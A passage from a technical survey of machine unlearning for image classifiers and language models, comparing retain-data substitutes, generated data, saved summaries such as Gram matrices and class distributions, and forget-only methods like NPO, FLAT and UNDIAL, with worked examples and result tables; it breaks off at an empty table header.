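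These results favour a retain set that mixes examples close to the forget set in topic, examples close to it in form, and general text for everything else. No experiment gives a minimum number of examples that applies to other unlearning tasks. A few hundred neighbours are a reasonable start, provided the practitioner tests the model on held-out neighbour questions and collects more examples if accuracy drops.

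### Public text and other substitutes

For general ability, public text is a workable replacement for a corpus that nobody outside the developer has seen. WikiText is an easy case, because most language models have probably trained on Wikipedia anyway. Even so, the outcome depends heavily on the method. Ling and colleagues report these percentages for Zephyr, where every method except gradient ascent also used retain text:

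| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| Gradient difference | 27.6 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |

A model unlearned with gradient difference seems to perform tolerably on MMLU, where it only has to rank four options, but it produced degenerate text every time it was asked to write out answers to questions with forget-related content added. RMU and RA² score almost the same on ordinary questions, but putting a hazardous question first lowers RMU's accuracy nearly to chance. WikiText protected general performance less well on a second model, Qwen3-8B, where MMLU accuracy fell from 72.9% to 66.6% with RA² and to 57.3% with RMU.

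Substitutes are harder to find for data from a narrow distribution, and an image experiment by Shamsian and colleagues gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by using one. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and had it forget a random selection of its training images. The goal was to lower accuracy on those images from 96% to about 82%, the model's accuracy on images it had never seen. For the retain set, they used pictures of the same ten kinds of object from another collection, ImageNet. The table compares test accuracy in that run with test accuracy in a run whose retain set was 5,000 real training images. The comparison is rough because the two retain sets differed in size.

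| Method | Real retain images | Substitute images |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.97 | 81.97 |
| OrthoGrad | 73.35 | 68.41 |
| GDR-GMA | 71.60 | 67.02 |
| SCAR | 78.92 | 68.32 |
| DUCK | 78.02 | 46.43 |

DUCK, which moves the internal features of each image to be forgotten towards those of a different class, was one of the two best methods with real data but by far the worst with substitutes. After unlearning with substitutes, the model classified 99.5% of the substitute images correctly but had lost its ability to do the original task. Training on correct answers can cause this drift.

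Before unlearning began, the original model classified only 49% of the substitute images correctly, against 82% of its own test images. A gap like that suggests that training on the substitute's labels will teach the model something new. Checking for one takes little compute, since it only requires running the unmodified model on the proposed substitute. A KL term avoids this problem, but it still controls behaviour only on inputs like the substitutes.

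### Getting more from each example

OrthoGrad, the method of Shamsian and colleagues, is designed for a small retain set. Most methods average the gradients of the retain examples and use the average to offset the forgetting step. OrthoGrad treats each example's gradient as a separate direction in which the forgetting step must not move. One update works as follows:

1. Attach low-rank adapters to the model. These are small added matrices, and only they will change.
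2. Draw a batch of forget examples and compute their average gradient.
3. Draw a batch of retain examples and compute a gradient for each one.
4. Turn the retain gradients into a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions (a standard procedure called QR decomposition).
5. Subtract from the forget gradient its component along each of those vectors.
6. Move the adapters so as to raise the forget loss along what is left, while also taking an ordinary training step on the retain batch. A setting between 0 and 1 divides the weight between the two.

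After the last update, the adapters are merged into the model.

In the earlier example, the subtraction greatly reduces how much a step raises the forget loss. The forget gradient is (3, 4) and the single retain gradient is (4, 3), which has length 5, so its unit vector is (0.8, 0.6). The component of the forget gradient along that vector is 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. Subtracting 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.84, 2.88) from (3, 4) leaves (−0.84, 1.12). To first order, a step of size 0.01 along this remainder changes the retain loss by 0.01 × (4 × −0.84 + 3 × 1.12) = 0 and raises the forget loss by 0.01 × (3 × −0.84 + 4 × 1.12) = 0.0196, compared with 0.25 for the unprojected step.

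The remainder has length 1.4, or 0.28 of the original 5, and the forgetting per step shrinks with the square of that ratio, to about 8% of its original value. Real models lose a similar amount. On CIFAR-10 the projected gradient kept 0.23 to 0.24 of its length on average, so a step of the same size achieves 5% to 6% of the forgetting. More or larger steps can make up for this, but larger steps make the first-order calculation less reliable.

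With one retain example, the average and the individual gradient are the same thing. The difference appears with two. Suppose a model has three parameters, the forget gradient is (1, 1, 1), and two retain examples have gradients (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0). Their average is (1, 0, 0), so the large disagreement along the second parameter has cancelled out. The table shows the change in each loss, in multiples of the step size:

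| Step direction | Forget loss | Retain example 1 | Retain example 2 | Retain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection: (1, 1, 1) | +3 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Perpendicular to the average: (0, 1, 1) | +2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Perpendicular to each example: (0, 0, 1) | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Projecting against the average gradient keeps the average loss steady, but one example can get worse while another gets better. Projecting against each example's gradient protects both but slows forgetting. A batch of 32 examples gives one protected direction if the gradients are averaged and up to 32 if they are kept separate, which is why separate gradients make better use of a small set. Knowledge outside the set is protected only to the extent that its gradients lie close to the protected directions. This may be why mixed batches worked better than single-class batches in the CIFAR-10 tests.

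The clearest evidence comes from speech recognition. Shamsian and colleagues made Whisper-Tiny, a small transcription model, unable to transcribe one speaker. They then measured the share of words it got wrong on other speech, which was 11.1% before unlearning. The results below are averages over five speakers.

| Variant | Words wrong on other speech (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 29.4 | 14.1 |
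| Separate gradients | 26.9 | 0.6 |
| Average gradient, adapters only | 41.2 | 25.7 |
| Separate gradients, adapters only | 16.4 | 0.3 |
| Full OrthoGrad, with the retain step added | 14.0 | 0.6 |

Without adapters, using separate gradients barely improves the mean result but makes results more reliable, since projecting against the average gradient worked for some speakers and failed badly for others. With adapters, the improvement is large. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was much smaller, less than two points of test accuracy with or without adapters. Where real retain data were available, SCAR and DUCK did better than OrthoGrad at forgetting random CIFAR-10 images.

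Separate gradients take more time and memory. On a larger image model, forgetting random images took 2,657 seconds with OrthoGrad and 1,105 with GDR-GMA, which projects averaged gradients. Adapters reduce the memory needed. The gradient for an adapter of 20 million parameters, the size that Gao and colleagues trained on Llama 2, takes 40 megabytes, so the gradients for a batch of 32 fit in 1.3 gigabytes. OrthoGrad should therefore be practical for language models, although Shamsian and colleagues tested it only on speech and images.

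### Choosing which examples to retain

GRACE, a method by Bushipaka and colleagues, uses gradients to choose examples when there are more candidates than the unlearning method can use. It averages the gradients of a few examples of the unwanted content (10 or 20 in the experiments) to get a forget direction. To save memory, it compresses every gradient by multiplying it with random vectors of +1s and −1s, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.

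GRACE puts the candidates whose gradients are most similar to the forget direction into a separate pool, from which it chooses the forget set. From every other candidate's gradient, it subtracts the component along the forget direction, much as OrthoGrad subtracts retain directions from a forget gradient. It then sorts these candidates into 10 or 20 clusters by what remains of their gradients, so that a common kind of example can't crowd out the rest.

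Within each cluster, GRACE first picks the example whose remaining gradient best matches the cluster's average. It then finds the part of the average that example doesn't account for, picks the example that best matches that part, and repeats until it has 10 examples. Near-duplicates add little to the match, so GRACE tends to skip them. The resulting retain set has 100 or 200 examples.

Bushipaka and colleagues tried this with four unlearning methods on two language models. They combined 100 Harry Potter examples with about 15,000 general instructions, and 200 hazardous biology examples with 20,000 medical instructions. Utility, scored from 0 to 1, was highest with GRACE in six of the eight combinations of method and model. The largest gain was for gradient difference on Llama 3.1 8B, where utility was 0.46 with GRACE and 0.30 and 0.21 with the two other selectors. For RMU on the same model,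 it was 0.265 with GRACE against 0.255, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Forgetting was about equally good with all three selectors.

Both rival selectors choose the retain examples least similar to the forget set, so the comparison doesn't show how much GRACE improves on random selection. Some of the gain also comes from GRACE's choice of forget examples. With one of the unlearning methods, replacing only the forget set with a rival's choice lowered utility from 0.57 to 0.55 on biology and from 0.48 to 0.45 on Harry Potter. Not subtracting the forget direction raised utility slightly but weakened forgetting, as would be expected if some retain examples were restoring the unwanted content. The subtraction may therefore reduce the need to screen retain examples by hand.

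GRACE needs a gradient for every candidate. At 200 tokens each, 20,000 candidates come to 4 million tokens. By the earlier rule of thumb, an 8-billion-parameter model would take about eight minutes to process these on one processor, and somewhat longer in practice because computing gradients separately is less efficient. A larger obstacle is that the pool in these experiments was the data on which the researchers had just fine-tuned the models, and public text that a model may never have been trained on could give less useful gradients. Selection reduces the computation needed to use a large collection, but someone with only a hundred lawful examples should use them all.

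## Generating retain data or saving a summary of it

Someone without the retain set or a suitable public replacement can generate examples when a deletion request arrives. Alternatively, an owner can save a summary of the retain set before the data become inaccessible. Both approaches could make unlearning retain-free, although some published methods still use real retain data for part of the work.

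### Generated text

Niu and colleagues tried generated text in GUARD, their method for weighting forget examples. Each example's score is the dot product of its gradient with the average retain gradient, and a higher score means a lower weight:

weight of example i = n × exp(−score of i / τ) ÷ (sum of exp(−score of j / τ) over all n forget examples)

The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are, and Niu and colleagues set it to 0.03. With this setting, two forget examples with scores of 0 and 0.03 get weights of 1.46 and 0.54. GUARD computes the weights once, before unlearning starts, so it needs only one average gradient from the retain set.

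An experiment tested whether generated text could supply that gradient. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a replacement retain set for each of three benchmarks. The prompts described only the format and topic of the missing data, which an organisation would usually still know after deleting the data.

- For TOFU, GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 new invented authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each, or about 4,000 pairs. None of these authors could share a name with an author in the forget set.
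- For MUSE's news articles, it wrote about 1.6 million tokens in the style of the BBC on sport, weather, business and the arts, because the forget set covers political news.
- For MUSE's books, it wrote about 0.5 million tokens of fantasy fiction about wizards and magical schools, without any character or place name from Harry Potter.

The three sets together cost about $40 in fees.

Niu and colleagues checked the generated text for forget content in two ways. They used an embedding model to compare the generated examples with the forget examples. The highest cosine similarity was 0.68, whereas paraphrases typically score at least 0.92 and identical embeddings score 1. They also used GPT-4 to look for people, places and other entities from the forget set, and it flagged under 3% of the examples. On TOFU that could still be more than 100 pairs, and GPT-4 had also written the examples it was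 checking.

The table gives scores for retained knowledge when the weights are added to negative preference optimization. The TOFU score measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, and the MUSE score measures how well the model answers questions about the retained texts.

| Source of the weights | TOFU | MUSE news | MUSE books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 98.6 | 55.2 | 66.9 |
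| No weights | 78.5 | 37.2 | 24.3 |
| Full retain set | 89.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| A random fifth of it | 87.2 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| Generated retain set | 86.1 | 46.5 | 47.0 |

Weights computed from generated text achieved 70% to 81% of the improvement that the full retain set made possible. Forgetting hardly changed, though it was weak on the news benchmark, where the score for knowledge of the forget set fell from 63.9 to about 45 regardless of the weights used. The generated authors share no facts with TOFU's retained authors, so the benefit presumably comes from the shared format and topic.

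In these results, generated text replaced the real retain data only in computing the weights. Negative preference optimization, as Niu and colleagues ran it, also has a retain loss, which still used the real retain set, so the results don't show that generated text can replace that set. GUARD could avoid real retain data entirely if it were combined with a method that has no retain loss, such as gradient ascent, but this combination preserves much less. Even with weights from the full retain set, the TOFU score after gradient ascent was 22.4, compared with 0.2 without weights.

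A practitioner could put generated text directly into the retain loss. With the ordinary training loss, the 4,000 generated pairs would teach the model facts about 200 more people who don't exist, but a KL term would avoid this. Neither loss would directly protect facts that appeared only in the deleted retain data, such as the biographies of TOFU's retained authors, because GPT-4 doesn't know them. Leaked forget content would also do more harm in a retain loss, because the model would be trained on each contaminated example. In an average gradient, 100 such examples out of 4,000 have little effect.

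### Generated images

Data-free distillation can generate training examples from an image classifier itself. It builds on knowledge distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). A third network, the generator, turns random noise into images. The student is trained to match the teacher's class probabilities on these images, while the generator is trained to produce images on which the two models' probabilities still differ. As training continues, the images cover more of what the teacher has learned.

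*Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of this technique for unlearning to gated knowledge transfer (GKT), which Chundawat and colleagues introduced in 2023. GKT needs only the trained model and the name of the class to forget, so it requires neither a forget set nor a retain set. It passes a generated image to the student only if the teacher gives the unwanted class a probability below a threshold (0.01 for ten-class datasets). The student is therefore never trained on a clear example of that class and doesn't learn it.

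The threshold has to be so low because generated images are rarely pure examples of one class. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler filter that removed only the images the teacher assigned to the unwanted class. With one network on CIFAR-10, the student still recognised that class 66% of the time. It had learned the class from images that the teacher assigned to other classes but gave some probability of belonging to the unwanted one.

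But GKT's filter also leads the generator to produce more images of the class to be forgotten. The generator's reward is the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is the sum, over all classes, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Suppose the digit 7 is to be forgotten. For an image to which the teacher assigns a 90% probability of being a 7 and the student 1%, the term for that class is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.05. For a retained digit to which the teacher assigns 90% and the student 60%, it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.36. The student never learns to match the teacher on 7s because the filter removes them, so the generator continues to get its largest reward for producing 7s. The filter then discards more and more images, including retained digits that look a little like a 7, and the student has less and less to learn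 from.

Zhang and colleagues make two changes in their own method, ISPF. They reverse the sign of the unwanted class's term in the generator's reward, so that the generator avoids that class. They also edit the teacher's answers instead of discarding images. A classifier computes a score for each class before turning the scores into probabilities. ISPF lowers the unwanted class's score to the smallest score of any class and shares the amount removed equally among the retained classes. For example, if the unwanted class scores 4 and two retained classes score 3 and 1, the edited scores are 1 for the unwanted class and 4.5 and 2.5 for the retained ones. The unwanted class's probability drops from 71% to 3%, while the first retained class remains 7.4 times as likely as the second. The student can therefore learn about retained classes even from an image that mostly resembles the unwanted one.

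The table shows accuracy on the retained classes, averaged over runs in which each class in turn was forgotten. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and AllCNN and ResNet18 are small convolutional networks. Accuracy on the forgotten class was 0% with GKT, ISPF and retraining.

| Model | SVHN, AllCNN | CIFAR-10, AllCNN | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.1 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
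| Data-free copy with nothing forgotten | 91.4 | 84.9 | 83.3 |
| GKT | 55.2 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| ISPF | 92.7 | 86.0 | 83.3 |

ISPF is about as accurate as a data-free copy of the whole model, so its remaining accuracy gap to a retrained model comes from the copying rather than the forgetting. The same holds on CIFAR-100, where ISPF reached 62.1% accuracy when forgetting one class, compared with 61.8% for the data-free copy and 70.4% for the retrained model.

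Zero accuracy on forgotten classes doesn't prove that a student has lost the information about them. In a relearning test on CIFAR-10, the AllCNN student needed 89% as many training steps as the retrained model to regain the forgotten class, which is close to the ideal of 100%. The ResNet18 student needed only 28%, so it had probably kept much of the information needed to recognise the class.

The method is hard to apply to language models. The student starts from random parameters and must relearn everything from generated examples, which for a large model could take nearly as much compute as pretraining. The filter and the edited scores also require the unwanted content to be an output class, such as "7" in a classifier, and a language model has no single output for one person's biography.

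### Summaries of each class

An owner who still has the data can save a summary of it, which is more reliable than generated images. In a classifier, the natural choice is to summarise the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes from each image just before the final layer assigns a class.

Besides the model and the forget set, the method in *Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) needs only the number of training examples in each class. It relies on neural collapse, the hypothesis that late in training the embeddings of a class gather around their average, and that this average converges to the class's weights in the final layer. If so, those weights can stand in for the class average. The method trains a small transformation of the embeddings that should leave these stand-ins where they are and move the embeddings of forget examples towards the mix of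 all classes. The number of examples in a class determines how much its stand-in counts. How well the method works depends on how completely the classes have collapsed. The original parameters also stay unchanged, so anyone who can remove the transformation gets the old model back.

A class average says nothing about how the examples vary around it. Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, therefore save the shape of each class as well. Before any deletion request, they fit a probability distribution to the embeddings of each class and keep only its parameters. The images and embeddings can then go. The fitting procedure chooses among five kinds of distribution:

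1. It tests whether the embeddings are consistent with a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve in many dimensions, and uses one if they are.
2. Otherwise, it checks whether the embeddings lie close to the surface of a sphere and point in roughly the same direction. If they do, it fits a distribution of directions and a separate one of lengths.
3. If they don't, it fits all five candidates to part of the data and compares them mainly by how well they predict the rest.

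PASS, an earlier technique for learning new classes, adds Gaussian noise to every class average, with the same spread in every direction and for every class. Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues argue that this poorly describes transformers, the type of network behind most current models. In both transformers they studied, every class lay near a sphere and clustered around one direction.

When a forget request arrives, DISCERN samples embeddings from the saved distributions of the retained classes and trains the final classifier to label them correctly. It passes real images of the unwanted class through the whole network with a forget loss, which trains the model either to assign them to other classes or to spread its predictions across the retained classes. Training on the sampled embeddings also lowers the unwanted class's score wherever retained classes lie, which helps with forgetting, because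 none of the samples belongs to that class. But the samples enter the network after its earlier layers, so they can't directly protect those layers. If the forget loss changes those layers, the embeddings of real images will drift away from the saved distributions.

Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues tested DISCERN on image classifiers with up to 100 classes. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on retained classes and its error on forgotten classes, which is close to zero if either is. After 20 deletions in sequence from the transformer ViT-B/16, DISCERN scored 0.797. The method that had done best when all the classes were removed at once fell from 0.918 to 0.048. For a single deletion, DISCERN was competitive but not clearly better than methods that save nothing, so the summary is mainly worth saving if an owner expects many deletion requests.

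Two of the methods in their comparison save a different kind of summary, an estimate of how much each parameter matters to the model's predictions. EWC, which comes from research on learning several tasks in succession, penalises changes to parameters that matter to retained knowledge. LF-SSD shrinks parameters that matter disproportionately to the forget set. This kind of summary has one number per parameter, so it takes as much storage as a full gradient.

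### Null-space projection

For a language model, which has no classes, an owner can summarise the activations that retained text produces in a layer. Suppose the layer multiplies each activation h, a list of d numbers, by a matrix U. Unlearning changes U to U + ΔU, so the output changes by ΔU h. If ΔU h = 0 for every retained activation, the outputs of this layer and the later layers stay exactly the same on retained text. This holds when every row of ΔU is perpendicular to every retained activation. The directions perpendicular to all retained activations form the null space.

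A fixed-size summary of the activations is enough to find their null space, so the activations themselves don't have to be kept. If the activations are the columns of a matrix H, the summary is the Gram matrix G = HHᵀ, which has d rows and d columns however much text went into it. For any direction x, xᵀGx is the sum of the squared dot products of x with the activations. The sum is zero only if x is perpendicular to all of them, so G and the activations have the same null space.

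Real activations usually extend at least slightly in every direction, so an exact null space may not exist. Wang and colleagues, in their method UUE, compute the eigenvectors of G, which are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the retained text uses it. They collect the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a threshold γ as the columns of a matrix W₂ and replace the update by its projection:

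N = W₂W₂ᵀ, and ΔU becomes ΔU N

Take a layer with d = 2 and retained activations (2, 1) and (4, 2), which lie on one line. Then

G = [20 10; 10 5], with eigenvalues 25 and 0

The eigenvector for eigenvalue 0 is (1, −2)/√5, which gives N = [0.2 −0.4; −0.4 0.8], where a semicolon separates the rows. Suppose the unlearning update is ΔU = [0 1; 1 0]. Without projection, it would change the output for the retain activation (2, 1) by (1, 2). The projected update is ΔU N = [−0.4 0.8; 0.2 −0.4], which changes that output by (−0.8 + 0.8, 0.4 − 0.4) = (0, 0). It still changes the output for a forget activation of (1, 3) by (2, −1).

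The projection can also block forgetting. A forget activation of (6, 3) lies on the same line as the retained ones, so no projected update can change the layer's output for it. When forget and retain text produce very similar activations, the practitioner has to raise γ and accept some damage. Wang and colleagues show that the total change in the layer's outputs over all retained activations is at most √γ times the size of the projected update. Adding a third retained activation, (0.1, −0.2), to the example raises the smaller eigenvalue from 0 to 0.05. This is still below a γ of 0.1, so the projection stays the same, and the output for the new activation changes by 0.22, within the limit of 0.32. G is a sum, so its eigenvalues grow with the amount of text, and a γ chosen for a small sample will be too strict for a large one.

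The matrix takes little computation to make and little space to store. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers with d = 4,096. One matrix takes 67 megabytes at four bytes per number, and a set covering every layer takes about 2.1 gigabytes. Adding each token's contribution increases the computation needed to run the model over the text by about 7%. OrthoGrad, by comparison, needs new retain gradients at every step.

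UUE inserts a matrix U after the feed-forward part of selected layers, initially set so that it changes nothing. For each forget example, it finds the activation that would make the original answer more likely. It then solves a single equation for the projected update that moves the layer's output towards the opposite of that activation. Wang and colleagues compute the Gram matrix from the retain data (neighbour data and WikiText) when the unlearning request arrives. UUE uses the retain data only for this, so a matrix saved earlier from the same text and model should give the same update, though they didn't test this.

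There is weaker evidence that a saved summary could replace retain data in a related method. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the directions that retained text uses most and applies a projection to keep low-rank adapters from acting on them. It also trains the model to give a prepared safe answer to each forget question. The method still has a retain loss on sampled retain data, and the paper's ablations suggest that this loss contributes to the result alongside the projection. A saved matrix could supply the projection, but the loss would still require retain examples.

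A matrix computed from all the training data includes the forget set and would protect it too. In the example, adding the forget activation (1, 3) gives G = [21 13; 13 14], which has no null space, so nothing could be forgotten. Subtracting the forget set's own Gram matrix, here [1 3; 3 9], restores the original G exactly. This works only if the forget activations come from the same model as the saved matrix. After any further fine-tuning, the owner would need a new matrix and couldn't compute one without the data. An owner could also save the average gradient that GUARD needs, and the same subtraction would work for it, although Niu and colleagues didn't try saving it.

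### Whether a summary may outlive its data

A duty to delete data can extend to what an organisation has derived from it. The General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information, in any format, relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under its Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national regulators sit, applied similar reasoning to trained models and considered a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. A summary would probably have to meet a comparable standard to be exempt from an obligation to delete personal data. For licensed material, the answer depends on whether the contract covers derived data, which the owner should settle before the licence ends.

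A summary usually reveals more about each example when it combines fewer of them, and the average of a single embedding is the embedding itself. DISCERN fits a Gaussian directly to any class with fewer than ten examples, so its summary of a tiny class may be close to a copy. In a face recognition system where each class is a person, even an average over hundreds of photographs describes one identifiable individual. Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues rule out kernel density estimates, which place a small Gaussian on every embedding, because anyone could read the embeddings back from them.

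Their own summaries can be much more compact. For ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, the 500 embeddings of a class contain 384,000 numbers, while the selection rules produce a distribution with at most about 1,540 parameters, including those for the lengths. That is too few to record all 500 images exactly, but someone could still learn something about an unusual image from them.

Anyone who has a Gram matrix computed from a small amount of text can test whether a particular passage was in that text. With 1,000 retained tokens and d = 4,096, at least 3,096 directions are exactly unused. Every activation that went into the matrix is perpendicular to all of them, but an activation from a new passage almost certainly isn't. The test is much weaker with millions of tokens, because few directions, if any, remain exactly unused. Adding random noise to the matrix would make individual passages harder to detect,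 but it would also distort the small eigenvalues that the projection depends on.

Old versions of the summary are also a risk, because subtracting the new Gram matrix from the one saved before a deletion gives the exact contribution of the deleted text. An owner who honours a deletion request should therefore update the summary and destroy earlier copies, including backups.

### Choosing between them

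| Approach | What it needs besides the model | When to prepare it | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text for weighting forget examples | Forget set; topic and format of the missing data | After the request | 7-billion-parameter language models, with real data still in the retain loss |
| Data-free distillation | Name of the class to forget | After the request | Small image classifiers |
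| Final-layer weights as class averages | Forget set; number of training examples per class | Before losing the data | Classifiers |
| Fitted class distributions | Forget set; distribution parameters for each class | Before losing the data | Image classifiers with up to 100 classes |
| Null-space projection | Forget set; one d × d matrix per edited layer | Before losing the data | Language models, but with retain data available at the time of the request |

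For an image classifier that has to forget whole classes, fitted distributions are the best-supported choice if the owner can still compute them, and ISPF is an option if not. For a language model, the Gram matrix is the most promising summary, and saved statistics can also support proofs about how closely an unlearned model matches the retrained one. None of these studies ran the projection from a saved matrix alone, so an owner who still has the data should test it first. They can save the matrix, unlearn a few examples without consulting the retain set, and then measure the damage on the retain set. The test also lets them choose γ, which would be hard to do once the data are gone.

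## Unlearning from the forget set alone

Without usable retain data, generated text or a saved summary, a practitioner has only the trained model and the forget set. Newer methods have largely solved gradient ascent's unbounded loss. To limit damage to the rest of the model, they either train the model to keep its predictions on harmless parts of the forget examples or leave most of its parameters unchanged. Neither protects neighbouring facts very well.

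### Slowing gradient ascent down

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, now serves mostly as a baseline, but newer methods still build on it. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, by dropping the preferred answer and keeping only the rejected one. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to the answer to be forgotten, and p₀ the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

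(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant. The loss approaches zero as p falls and can't go any lower. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2r ÷ (1 + r), where r = (p/p₀)^β

At the start p equals p₀, so the weight is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has lowered the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by 50. Then r = e^(−5) ≈ 0.0067 and the weight is about 0.013, whereas gradient ascent would keep it at 1. A smaller β delays the slowdown, and as β approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent.

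Because p is the probability of the whole answer, the slowdown depends on the answer's length. If log p falls by 50 nats, each token of a 10-token answer keeps under 1% of its original probability on average, while each token of a 100-token answer keeps about 61%. A β that suits short answers may therefore prevent the model from forgetting long passages. SimNPO, a later variant, avoids this by using the average log-probability per token.

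The weight delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. When Zhang and colleagues removed 10% of the TOFU authors, only the version with a retain loss reached meaningful forget quality while keeping most of the model's utility. The retain loss mattered more as the share of authors to forget grew. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that when NPO was run on MUSE's news articles without a retain loss, the model's behaviour on the forget set barely changed at first, then the model forgot briefly and collapsed. Someone using NPO without retain data would have to stop training at the right moment, with nothing to show when that is.

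### Training towards a template answer

*LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces FLAT, a method that pairs each forget prompt with a template answer, usually "I don't know". Training raises the probability of the template answer and lowers that of the original answer, without using a reference copy of the model.

To balance the two parts, they start from an f-divergence, a type of measure of how far one distribution departs from another. KL divergence is one example. Call the distribution of prompts with template answers E and that of prompts with original answers F. The divergence is the average over F of f(E/F), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The loss follows in four steps:

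1. A convex function never goes below its tangent lines. For any number u, therefore, f(t) ≥ ut − f*(u), where f* is a function called the conjugate of f.
2. Set t = E/F and let u be the value of some function g for each prompt and answer. Averaging over F gives: divergence ≥ (average of g over E) − (average of f*(g) over F). The first term is an average over E because weighting by E/F turns averages over F into averages over E.
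3. The best possible g turns the inequality into an equality. Wang and colleagues replace it with a fixed function g* for each type of divergence, applied to P, the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of an answer.
4. Reversing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss: −g*(P of the template) + f*(g*(P of the original answer)).

For KL divergence, g*(v) = v and f*(u) = e^(u−1), so the loss is e^(P_original − 1) − P_template, where P is the average probability the model gives each answer. If P is 0.9 for the original answer and 0.2 for the template, the loss is 0.905 − 0.2 = 0.705. The lowest possible loss is about −0.63, when the original answer has probability 0 and the template 1. The loss is bounded because it uses probabilities instead of their logarithms, which also makes a token's effect on the gradient shrink as its probability falls.

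The derivation doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other knowledge. The two sets of answers are fixed, so training can't change the divergence between them, only how well the model's probabilities distinguish them. The theorem Wang and colleagues prove doesn't give this guarantee either, since it concerns the error in estimating that divergence from a limited number of examples.

On TOFU, with 1% of the authors to forget and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, utility stayed at 0.636 to 0.639, compared with 0.635 before unlearning. Forget quality was 0.054 for three of FLAT's four versions and 0.029 for the KL version, against 0.014 for gradient ascent and 0.007 for NPO. Three other methods also reached 0.054, two of them using retain data. TOFU's smallest deletion is an easy test, however, and results on MUSE's news articles were much less even:

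| Method | Retain data used | Verbatim recall of forget set | Knowledge of forget set | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | – | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| NPO | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FLAT, total variation | No | 1.7 | 13.6 | 31.8 |
| FLAT, Jensen-Shannon | No | 1.9 | 36.2 | 38.5 |
| FLAT, Pearson | No | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| FLAT, KL | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
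| Gradient difference | Yes | 4.9 | 27.5 | 6.7 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL retain term | Yes | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |

The best versions of FLAT kept more than half of the retained knowledge, far more than gradient difference kept with real retain data. But the KL version, which Wang and colleagues consider the most consistent of the four, left the model unable to answer anything. This failure would not show in the forget scores alone, because such a model appears to have forgotten perfectly. Anyone choosing among the versions needs some questions about other subjects, at least for testing.

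FLAT had a small effect when the target was a Harry Potter book. Wang and colleagues had each model continue passages from the book and measured how much the continuations overlapped with the real text. They then compared this overlap with that of a model that had never trained on the book. The gap was 1.53 before unlearning and 1.32 after FLAT with KL divergence. NPO narrowed it to 1.26 but reduced fluency more than FLAT did.

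Wang and colleagues also argue that retain data can do harm. Different questions often have similar answers, so training on retained answers might blur the boundary between what the model keeps and what it forgets. But in their own test on TOFU, replacing the template answers in FLAT's KL version with retain examples sharpened that boundary by improving both forgetting and retention. The average probability of the forgotten answers fell from 0.76 to 0.33, while the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on the retain set rose from 0.875 to 0.924.

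Most scores for real authors and world facts did get slightly worse. A retain set about invented authors does little to preserve what a model knows about real ones, which is a reason to make retain data more varied rather than to do without it.

The choice of template also involves a trade-off. When Wang and colleagues used random ordinary answers instead of "I don't know" with Llama 2, overlap on the retain set rose from about 0.88 to 0.96, but forget quality dropped to between 0.007 and 0.014.

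### Editing the model's own predictions

Self-distillation trains a model to match an edited copy of its own predictions, which gives unlearning a definite end point. Suppose a forget example contains the sentence "She was born in Lisbon". After "She was born in", the original model gives Lisbon a probability of 0.70 and three other cities 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. UNDIAL, the method of Dong and colleagues, subtracts a constant γ from the score (or logit) of the actual next token before the scores are converted to probabilities. With γ = 3, Lisbon's probability drops to 0.10 and those of the other cities rise to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. The model then trains to match these new probabilities, which stay fixed throughout training.

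Dong and colleagues first tested UNDIAL on text that a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, had memorised. They measured how much of the text the model could still reproduce, and used the MAUVE score to compare its ordinary writing with human writing (higher means closer).

| Model | Extraction of memorised text | MAUVE | Average accuracy on six question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
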